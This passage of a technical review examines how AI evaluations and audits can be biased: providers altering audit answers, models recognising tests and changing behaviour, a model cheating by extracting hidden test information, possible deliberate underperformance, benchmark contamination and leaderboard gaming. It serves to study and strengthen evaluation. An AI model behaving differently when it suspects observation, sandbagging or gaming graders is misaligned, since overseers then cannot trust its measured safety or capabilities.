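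The choice of cases matters more when the groups differ in size. Suppose the first group has 1,500 applicants and the second 500, with the same approval rates as before. One decision in the smaller group moves the gap three times as far as one in the larger group, so the auditor should check the smaller group first. If the auditor uses all 200 checks there, the gap could still widen by up to 50 points, compared with 77 if all the checks go to the larger group. The general formula gives a minimum of 43 points, but it is exact only when the groups are equal in size and the company never reverses the gap.

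An auditor may also want the checked cases to represent the current model fairly, but this reduces protection somewhat. In the example with equal groups, suppose the auditor must check 100 cases from each group, and the gap in those cases must be within 5 points of the true gap. The minimum then rises from 70 to 78.5 points, most of the way to the figure for random selection.

Verma and colleagues also tested two real types of model, logistic regression and a small neural network. The gap widened less than the theory allows because neither type can produce every pattern of decisions. Choosing cases near the model's decision boundary protected better than choosing them at random. Both findings fit the income example, in which the model's limits reduce what the auditor has to check.

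### Altered answers during the audit

All these results assume truthful answers during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues drop that assumption in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) and calculate the minimum number of answers a provider would have to alter to pass. This number is the amount by which the gap between the groups exceeds the permitted level, multiplied by the number of audited cases in the smaller group. In an audit of 400 cases, half from each group, a provider whose gap is 1 percentage point over the limit would have to alter two answers.

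The auditor can look for alterations by including k cases whose true answers it already knows. If the provider alters m of n answers, the chance of catching at least one alteration is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where q is the probability that the provider can't tell such a case from the others. With q at 1 and 50 known cases among the 400, the auditor would catch two alterations 22% of the time and 40 alterations more than 99% of the time. This is the reasoning behind audits that hide the cases that count inside a much larger set, since the provider then has to alter many more answers.

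An auditor who has no known answers to check against can't detect altered answers through the provider's interface alone. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that if the provider controls the only interface, altered answers that meet the standard are indistinguishable from the answers of a model that really meets it. The evaluator who couldn't separate a failure rate of 1% from one of 5% had the same problem. Asking more questions doesn't help, so the auditor needs a second source outside the provider's control, such as observations of what ordinary users receive.

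*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. An audit can still be accurate when the provider alters answers in response to the auditor's running estimate, if the probability of an alteration stays below one half at every step, whatever has happened before. Truthful answers then outweigh altered ones. The audit takes a similar number of questions, plus an extra number that depends on how often alterations happen. A system that always alters its answer to a particular question violates the condition.

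### From classifiers to language models

None of these audit theorems covers language models, but part of the setup carries over easily. If a grader marks each response as a pass or a failure, a language model also assigns one of two labels to every prompt, and the failure rate replaces the gap. If a developer could then change the outcome on every unaudited prompt, an audit of 10,000 prompts from a pool of a million would still allow the pool's failure rate to lie anywhere in a range 99 percentage points wide.

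The difficult assumption is that the developer could do this without changing the audited answers. Language models can memorise a great deal, but training on one prompt usually changes the responses to similar prompts too. To the extent that it does, the audited answers constrain the rest, as they did for the income rule, and a well-chosen sample could beat a random one. Extending the impossibility result would require evidence that a developer can make a model treat audited prompts differently from very similar ones without making the model much worse.

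The rule that the model must keep its audited answers also needs rewriting. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the auditor would have to compare failure rates over repeated runs and allow for chance. The comparison also works only if the model responds to the repeated prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model that recognises an evaluation and acts on that knowledge could break the link between evaluation and deployment. Such a model could keep every audited answer and still behave differently in use.

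### A simple inspection game

Sampling can also serve to deter violations, and then the evaluator doesn't need an accurate estimate. Suppose a provider gains g from a violation and pays a penalty F if an inspector happens to check. If the inspector checks at random with probability q, a violation brings the provider g − qF on average, so inspection deters a provider who cares only about this average when

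q > g/F

If the penalty for a violation is 50 times the gain from it, inspecting just over 2% of cases is enough to deter violations. If inspectors detect only half of the violations in the cases they inspect, the inspection rate has to double.

The inspector has costs too. Let c be the cost of an inspection and ℓ the harm from a violation that nobody catches.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
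|---|---|---|
| Provider complies | provider 0, inspector −c | provider 0, inspector 0 |
| Provider violates | provider g − F, inspector −c | provider g, inspector −ℓ |

If c is less than ℓ and g is less than F, neither side can settle on one choice. An inspector who expects compliance won't check, so the provider gains by violating, which makes checking worthwhile again. In equilibrium, the inspector checks at random with probability g/F, and the provider violates at random with probability c/ℓ. If an undetected violation does 20 times as much harm as an inspection costs, the provider violates 5% of the time. Raising the penalty makes inspections less frequent but doesn't change how often the provider violates. An inspector who can publicly commit to a rate slightly above g/F does better, because the provider's best response is then to comply every time.

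Random checks add relatively little work for services with a lot of traffic, because the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of responses. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes them for auditing companies that run language models for others and might not run the model they promised. If one response in ten is dishonest and each check of a dishonest response has only a 1% chance of exposing it, about 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of detecting the problem.

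Two premises of the game may fail when the inspected party is a model. One is that the model can't tell when it is being inspected. Suppose the inspector checks a fraction q of cases, and the model recognises 80% of inspections and never mistakes real use for one. When a case looks real to the model, the chance that it is an inspection is q(1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8q). If the penalty is 50 times the gain, the inspector has to check more than 9.3% of cases to deter the model, instead of 2%. If the model recognises every inspection, only checking every case deters it.

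The other premise is that the penalty matters to the model. The developer pays any fine. It can also retrain or withdraw the model, but that affects the model's behaviour beforehand only if the model anticipates the consequence and acts to avoid it. If it doesn't, F is effectively zero and no inspection rate satisfies the condition. Training on the violations that inspectors find could still reduce violations without such foresight, but the improvement would carry over to real use only to the extent that the model treats inspections and real use alike. The game fits developers better, because they lose money and customers when an inspector catches them, and whether they can spot an inspection depends partly on how the inspector gets access.

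## Experiments on models that recognise tests

The bias from a system that responds to its tests depends on how often it recognises them and how much its behaviour then changes. Researchers who study evaluation awareness have separately asked whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it says so, and whether its behaviour changes as a result. Recognising tests biases a sample only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the bias may be large even if the model never mentions tests.

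### Telling a test from real use

Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models whether each came from an evaluation or from real use (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*). They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

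Li and colleagues ran a similar test on 12 models with 746 transcripts. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark, and its rating was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The transcripts differed from those in the earlier test, so comparing its 0.83 with this 0.89 doesn't measure progress. But in each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest, which suggests that models are getting better at recognising tests.

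The scores also depend on which question the evaluator asks. GPT-5.4 almost never rated transcripts from GDPval as tests when asked about the motive for the interaction, but did so more than 89% of the time when asked where the transcript came from. Both answers are reasonable, since GDPval is a benchmark made up of realistic professional tasks. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between many of the models.

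Writing style also affects how test-like a transcript seems. When six models judged one another's real-use transcripts, all six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. The identity of the model that wrote the transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings. An evaluator who compares one model's test transcripts with another model's real-use transcripts is therefore partly measuring style.

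The bias formula uses a recognition rate, r, which AUROC alone doesn't provide. A model that suspects tests more readily will catch more of them, but it will also mistake more real users for testers. If f is the share of real interactions that the model mistakes for tests, and the model fails at rate t when it suspects a test and at rate u otherwise, the bias becomes (r − f)(t − u). The bias is therefore zero if the model is equally suspicious of tests and real interactions. The table shows what three values of AUROC imply, assuming that the ratings of test and real transcripts follow bell curves with the same spread.

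| AUROC | Tests recognised if f is 5% | Tests recognised if f is 20% | Largest possible r − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 26% | 56% | 38 points |
| 0.83 | 38% | 69% | 50 points |
| 0.89 | 54% | 81% | 61 points |

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on recognition, because a model that can sort transcripts when asked may never consider whether it is being tested while it works on a task. Treating the scores this way assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

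### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026, examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. Another language model played the user and made up the tool output. AISI also studied how a model could recognise such a test. The model could notice from the task, such as a request to make an AI system less protective of itself, or from the environment, if the user or the tool output seemed fake.

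To separate the effect of the environment from that of the task, AISI took its staff's real sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, summarised the task in each, and ran the same kind of task in a simulated environment. It then showed models a real session and a simulated one, and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation. Because the tasks were similar, a model had to rely mainly on the environment. Most models did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

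When the simulated session was a sabotage scenario, every model picked it as the more test-like. Their explanations often mentioned the sensitive situation and high stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also concludes that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario looks.

All of AISI's real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the simulated sessions each model judged were its own. The style effect Li and colleagues found could therefore have made it easier or harder for some models to compare real and simulated sessions. The contrast between ordinary tasks and sabotage scenarios is more reliable because both had the same style difference.

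AISI argues that cues in the task need not invalidate a test. If real users gave a model the same sensitive tasks, it would suspect a test just as often, so r and f would be equal. But companies probably don't yet give models many of the high-stakes tasks that worry safety evaluators, so nobody can yet check how suspicious a model would be when the task is real.

### What models say unprompted

AISI also searched the models' answers, and the reasoning they write out before answering, for mentions of being tested. The pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Mentions counted even when the model didn't firmly believe it was being tested, and models often raised the idea and then carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI couldn't read its reasoning.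 AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, so its results don't show whether raising the possibility of a test made models behave better.

Models can mention tests less often without prompting even as they get better at recognising them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's later comparison of Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When AISI asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% of tests to 2.3%. An evaluator who tracked only these mentions would have concluded that recognition was declining.

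The measured rate of evaluation awareness also depends on whether the evaluator can read the model's full reasoning. Some companies show outsiders only a summary. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of evaluation awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning but only 2.6% of the summaries.

Training can raise the rate considerably. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared successive versions of the open model OLMo 3. The rate was similar after the first two training stages that follow pretraining, and much higher after the last, which rewards the model for answers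 that a program can verify. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to anticipate what a grader will reward and, as a by-product, to recognise when it is being graded.

Other measurements are much lower. The rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of six open models' answers to an honesty test. These rates come from different tasks and judges, so they can't be ranked against AISI's. Anthropic nevertheless reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than its earlier models did. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment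 because the model mentioned tests so often.

Models also sometimes mention the possibility of a test when they are talking to real users. Donnelly and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, said in its reasoning that someone might be evaluating it. The rate was 14.0% on HarmBench and 7.5% on StrongREJECT, two sets of harmful requests, and 9.5% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. If these mentions were a complete measure of recognition, r − f would be 4.5 points for HarmBench and −2 points for StrongREJECT. Some WildChat users were themselves trying to break the model's safeguards, so suspicion in those conversations isn't always a mistake. But an evaluator who measured only the HarmBench rate would overstate the difference between testing and real use.

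Test recognition is harder to measure when a model doesn't mention it. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. With a system prompt that reminded it of this role, it used the sign on 99.7% of MMLU's exam questions but 5.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests. This suggests that it identified tests by their resemblance to exam questions, although the training may have taught it to do so. The researchers also tried three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity, and none predicted the sign consistently better than chance.

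Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in all six of their models that separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But the strength of this pattern on a given prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Either many models recognise tests without saying so, or the pattern reflects other differences between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, such as their format.

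### Suppressing recognition

Researchers try to suppress recognition to find out whether it changes behaviour. Suppose a model fails 1% of tests, and 3% of the same tests once it no longer recognises them. If nothing else has changed, recognition lowered the measured failure rate by 2 percentage points. An evaluator who could suppress recognition without changing anything else wouldn't need to know how often the model recognises tests, because the difference in failure rates already reflects that frequency.

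The usual method is steering, in which researchers add or subtract a pattern of internal activity associated with tests. Angell and colleagues used it to make harmful answers more common. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that on a sample of HarmBench prompts, QwQ, an open reasoning model, mentioned being evaluated 22.9% of the time. Steering lowered this to zero in one direction and raised it to 54.7% in the other. The method clearly controls what the model says about tests, but Donnelly and colleagues report that its effect on safety-related behaviour varied in both size and direction between models.

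Anthropic has applied steering to its own models before release. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* explains that when Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6 and published the result in the system card, the report released with the model. In the passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while other measures hardly changed.

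Anthropic gives two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, in which case the tests understate the risk. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model notices misuse, and it would do the same with a real user. On the second explanation, r and f are about equal and the original test was accurate. Suppressing the suspicion would then create a failure that real users would never see. Measuring how often the model suspects a test in real conversations could help decide between them.

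### When the suppression method is the cause

A third possibility is that steering makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whatever it believes about being tested. Feng and colleagues measured this in QwQ-32B. They identified neurons whose activity differed between sentences of the model's reasoning that mentioned a test and sentences that did not. They then held those neurons at their average level in the sentences that did not.

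Across several models and benchmarks, the rate of mentions ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%. Fixing 5,000 neurons cut it to at most 1.4% without reducing accuracy on general tasks. QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests. To test whether the missing mentions caused this, the researchers looked only at questions on which the model mentioned no test either with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the same number of neurons were chosen at random. Something other than the missing mentions was therefore reducing refusals.

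They next repeated the intervention but left alone the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model directly towards refusing. This allowed them to divide the fall in refusals into three parts:

| Source of the fall in refusals | Share |
|---|---|
| Direct effect of the neurons on refusal | 48–57% |
| Missing mentions of a test | 4–10%, possibly zero |
| Unspoken recognition and other internal changes | 39–47% |

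If suppression lowered refusals by 10 points, about five of those points would be unrelated to recognising tests. Recognition would account for at most the other five, because the third row includes internal changes of any kind. This division comes from one model and one benchmark and doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's results, but it shows that a steering experiment without such a control can overstate the bias by a factor of two or more.

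### Small effects and opposite effects

Several experiments have found little change in behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who added sentences about evaluation to open models' reasoning or removed them. This changed the answers little, if at all. The result agrees with the second row of the table, but it doesn't show whether recognition matters when a model leaves it unstated. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites another study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. The compliance gap is the difference between how often a model goes along with requests when it thinks its answers are being observed and how often it does so when it thinks they aren't.

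On ordinary tasks, recognising a test may mostly affect how a model presents its answers. In one test in *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), telling the open model GPT-OSS-20B that it was being evaluated made its reasoning more than 1,000 characters longer. Accuracy did not change consistently, falling by 4 points at one reasoning setting and rising by 8 at another.

The clearest contrary result is from Apollo Research and OpenAI, who edited models' reasoning in tests for covert rule-breaking. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that reasoning about being evaluated could reduce covert actions and that removing this reasoning could increase them. Recognising a test may change models' behaviour more in tests of deception than in the tests Knecht and colleagues used, or the results may differ because of the models tested.

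A small average effect can also hide large effects that cancel out. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides Qwen3-32B's mentions of tests into two kinds, those where the model reasons that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions and those where it reasons that the user is testing its boundaries. On a set of safety prompts, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind than after the second. Inserting sentences of these kinds into its reasoning moved compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 trials, so the reasoning at least partly caused the difference.

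The same model can therefore seem more dangerous on some tests and safer on others because it recognises them. If recognition raised compliance by 15 points on half the prompts and lowered it by 15 on the rest, the average would not change, but an audit for rare failures that drew mostly on one half could still be far off. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes measuring the gap between matched prompts that look more and less like tests, with harmless prompts as a check. However, it defines the gap as an absolute value, and an evaluator also needs the sign to correct an estimate.

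Capability tests can also err in both directions. Li and colleagues write that a model may deliberately underperform, which makes a dangerous skill appear weaker than it is, or may use its knowledge that the task is a test to find a shortcut, which makes the skill appear stronger.

### Three estimates for one model

The second kind of error became a practical problem in June 2026, when METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected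 answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting the runs as failures, which is METR's standard method, gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with tasks it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a long horizon. The sample then depends on the model's behaviour, and no inclusion probability that METR set in advance can correct for that.

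METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

This case shows how much cheating can change an estimate, but not that the model cheated because it recognised the tests. METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation environment. But if the model would cheat a customer's automatic checks just as readily, it isn't responding to tests in particular. It would be an unreliable worker in both settings, and the 11.3-hour estimate might be a fair description of its useful work.

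When there are few such runs, an evaluator can repeat them with the shortcut removed. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, after finding 11 problems that a group of agents had solved in unintended ways. After it blocked the leaked answers, the agents still solved eight of the 11, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as failures would have lowered it by about 0.9 points. These effects are small because BrowseComp has many problems. A time horizon can depend on a few long tasks, so a few such runs could change it more.

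### Which inputs have been measured

Researchers have measured recognition (r) more than any other input to the bias formula, but only as a range. The rate at which a model mentions unprompted that it is being tested gives a lower limit on r, and the rate at which it recognises a test when asked gives an approximate upper limit. AISI's figures for Opus 4.6 are 2.3% and 45.5%.

Researchers have hardly studied f, the share of real interactions that models mistake for tests, although it can matter just as much. Suppose a model distinguishes tests from real interactions with an AUROC of 0.89 and never fails when it suspects a test. If f is 5%, its failure rate in tests will be about half its rate in real use, and if f is 20%, less than a quarter.

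The effect of recognition on behaviour, t − u, is the least certain input. Feng and colleagues provide an upper limit on the combined effect of t − u and r for QwQ-32B's refusals. Anthropic's published results for Opus 4.6 indicate the direction of the effect but lack a control for the side effects of steering. None of these experiments measured d, the failure rate in real use, so none could compare the calculated bias with a test's actual error.

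## Observed cases of developers and providers adapting to known tests

A model that never recognises a test can still get an inflated score if its developer has already seen the test items or its training data included them. This adaptation happens between rounds of testing, often unintentionally.

### Leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

The 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from public code repositories, which also contain the original fixes. A developer who trains on public code may therefore train on the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

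OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter of that name.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, for up to 15 turns each. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. This proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks were affected or estimate how much the exposure raised scores.

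The benchmark also had faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions because they required details or features that the description never mentioned. If no model could pass any of the flawed problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Near that ceiling, remembering the original fix is one of the few ways left to raise a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

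Random sampling doesn't protect against leaked items, because they are part of the pool. If a model can solve 60% of new tasks like those in the pool and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the pool, it will score 68% on the full pool, and its scores on random samples will average 68% too.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI later reported that scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the rise came from better models, exposure to the tasks, or both.

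### The best of many entries

Developers can also adapt without seeing any test items, by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, users write a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there shortly before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped.

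To test the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the confidence intervals overlap. They do, and chance would often produce a gap this large. But a provider who sees both scores and publishes only the higher one biases the result upward. The margins of error, about 21 points, imply a standard error of nearly 11 points per entry. With that standard error, the highest score among 27 identical entries would overrate the model by about 21 points on average.

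The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the strategy and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the spread they assumed between variants was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on Arena's side, adds that the simulation mixes picking a lucky variant, which distorts the score, with picking a truly better one, which is what a benchmark is for. That distinction is fair, so the simulated gain overstates the distortion. But Arena's lower figure depends on every variant getting 3,000 votes, and the bias is larger with fewer.

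To remedy this, Arena collects new votes after a model's release. These votes are unbiased because nobody used them to choose the variant. In September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, published a policy under which a score stays preliminary until enough new votes have come in (LMArena, 2025). If the old votes stay in the average, part of the bias remains. With 2,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 from after it, half the bias would remain.

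New votes also can't show whether a variant is better in general or only suits the people who vote on Arena. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena conversations could have a similar effect. Raising the share of this data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts from the leaderboard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the figure doesn't measure the gain on the live leaderboard.

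The paper has several authors from Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. The data both sides share still support the paper's central criticism, which Willison thought Arena's first reply did not address. Letting providers test dozens of variants and hide all but one score rewards them for doing so. If Arena published all the scores, readers could at least allow for the number of attempts.

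### Limiting what scores reveal

A series of scores can reveal information about a hidden test's answers even if nobody leaks an item. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 random answer sheets to a test of 10,000 true-or-false questions, reverses all the answers on each sheet that scores below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets. The combined sheet would score about 60%, although the developer knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on new questions.

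*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind and proposes a leaderboard that resists it. The leaderboard announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The random sheets differ by only about half a percentage point, so with a step of 3 points the leaderboard would almost certainly repeat the first sheet's score every time, and the developer could not tell which sheets scored higher.

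The general proof works by counting. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of η the Ladder can announce at most about 1/η improvements. That limits how many different histories of feedback a developer could receive, and therefore how many different submissions the feedback could lead to. Ordinary sampling theory can then bound the error for all of them at once. For k submissions and n items, and with a suitable step, the error in the best score so far is at most of the order of

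(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions has little effect on the error bound because it appears only inside the logarithm. The bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of test items, so halving it takes roughly eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for the standard error of a single random sample. The Ladder also doesn't report how good a submission is if it fails to beat the record.

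*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to protect answers to a wider range of questions. The analyst can freely examine a training set but cannot see a second set, the holdout. The analyst can ask for any average, such as a model's accuracy, and a program calculates it on both sets. If the two results agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The holdout can no longer be used once the budget runs out.

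With high probability, every answer is then close to the true value for the population, even if the analyst chooses each question based on earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout. The program can report far fewer disagreements, so the holdout lasts longest for analysts who rarely overfit their training data.

Both proofs assume that the hidden items are a random sample from the population of interest and that the developer learns about them only through the reported results. If the items were in a model's training data, the second assumption is false from the first submission. The Ladder would report the model's high score as an improvement, and the reusable holdout would also return a high accuracy. Using either procedure from the start would not have prevented the problem that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

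### Rankings on newly collected tests

Reusing a test has often done less harm than the worst case allows. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and improvements on the old tests corresponded to larger improvements on the new ones. If the newest models had merely adapted to the old tests, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

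In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion from more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and the organisers use another part for the final ranking. The two sets of scores usually agreed well.

These studies mainly concern developers who saw scores, since the test items were not part of the standard training data. Language models, however, learn from much of the public internet, which can include test items. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on new problems written to match GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems. Some model families did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little sign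 of overfitting. Scores also tended to drop more for models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems.

When models were tested on new ImageNet items, their ranking changed much less than their scores did, but a drop of 11 points can change whether a model passes a fixed threshold.

### When the provider sees the searches

Regulators' tests can fail in the same way. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade outlet, republished a Reuters investigation of how Meta responded to complaints about scam ads in Japan. Meta keeps a public library of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. Internal documents show that it knew Japanese regulators searched this library as a "simple test" of its efforts against scam ads. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that the library's Japanese users searched for most, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted seemingly fraudulent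 ads from both the library and Meta's platforms.

Meta staff wrote that they wanted such content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and on the last four days of the effort they found none. A prominent Japanese legislator said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the compulsory identity checks for advertisers that Meta had feared. Meta later compiled lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for.

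Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms altogether. He argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

The deletions were real, but they made the regulators' searches useless as a sample of all scam ads. Suppose 1,000 scam ads are running and the regulators' searches return 100 of them. Deleting those 100 removes every ad the regulators can see but only 10% of the total. The fall in user reports would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the regulators' keywords, although Meta compiled that figure itself. Godinot and colleagues use the case to show how a provider can manipulate an audit if it can see the auditor's queries. They describe the deletions as a substitute for systematic filtering, but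 Reuters also reports a wider enforcement drive in Japan.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software and pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. The test procedure was public and standardised, so testing more cars in the laboratory would only have produced more false passes. Researchers at West Virginia University had measured the excess emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

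### How quickly a design uses up its items

The sampling design affects how much a developer can gain by learning the test questions. In a published set of 100 questions, such as those from *tinyBenchmarks*, learning the answer to one question the model previously failed adds about one percentage point to the score. If the evaluator instead draws 100 questions at random from 14,000 each time, learning one answer adds less than 0.01 percentage points on average.

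Random draws spread the exposure over more items, but they still use up the pool. Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 items and tests 250 of them in each round, and the developer records every item it sees. Each item has a 95% chance of not being drawn in a given round, so after k rounds the developer has seen, on average, a share of 1 − 0.95^k of the pool. The table shows how much of the next test the developer would already know.

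| Rounds so far | Same 250 items every time | New random draw each round | No item used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
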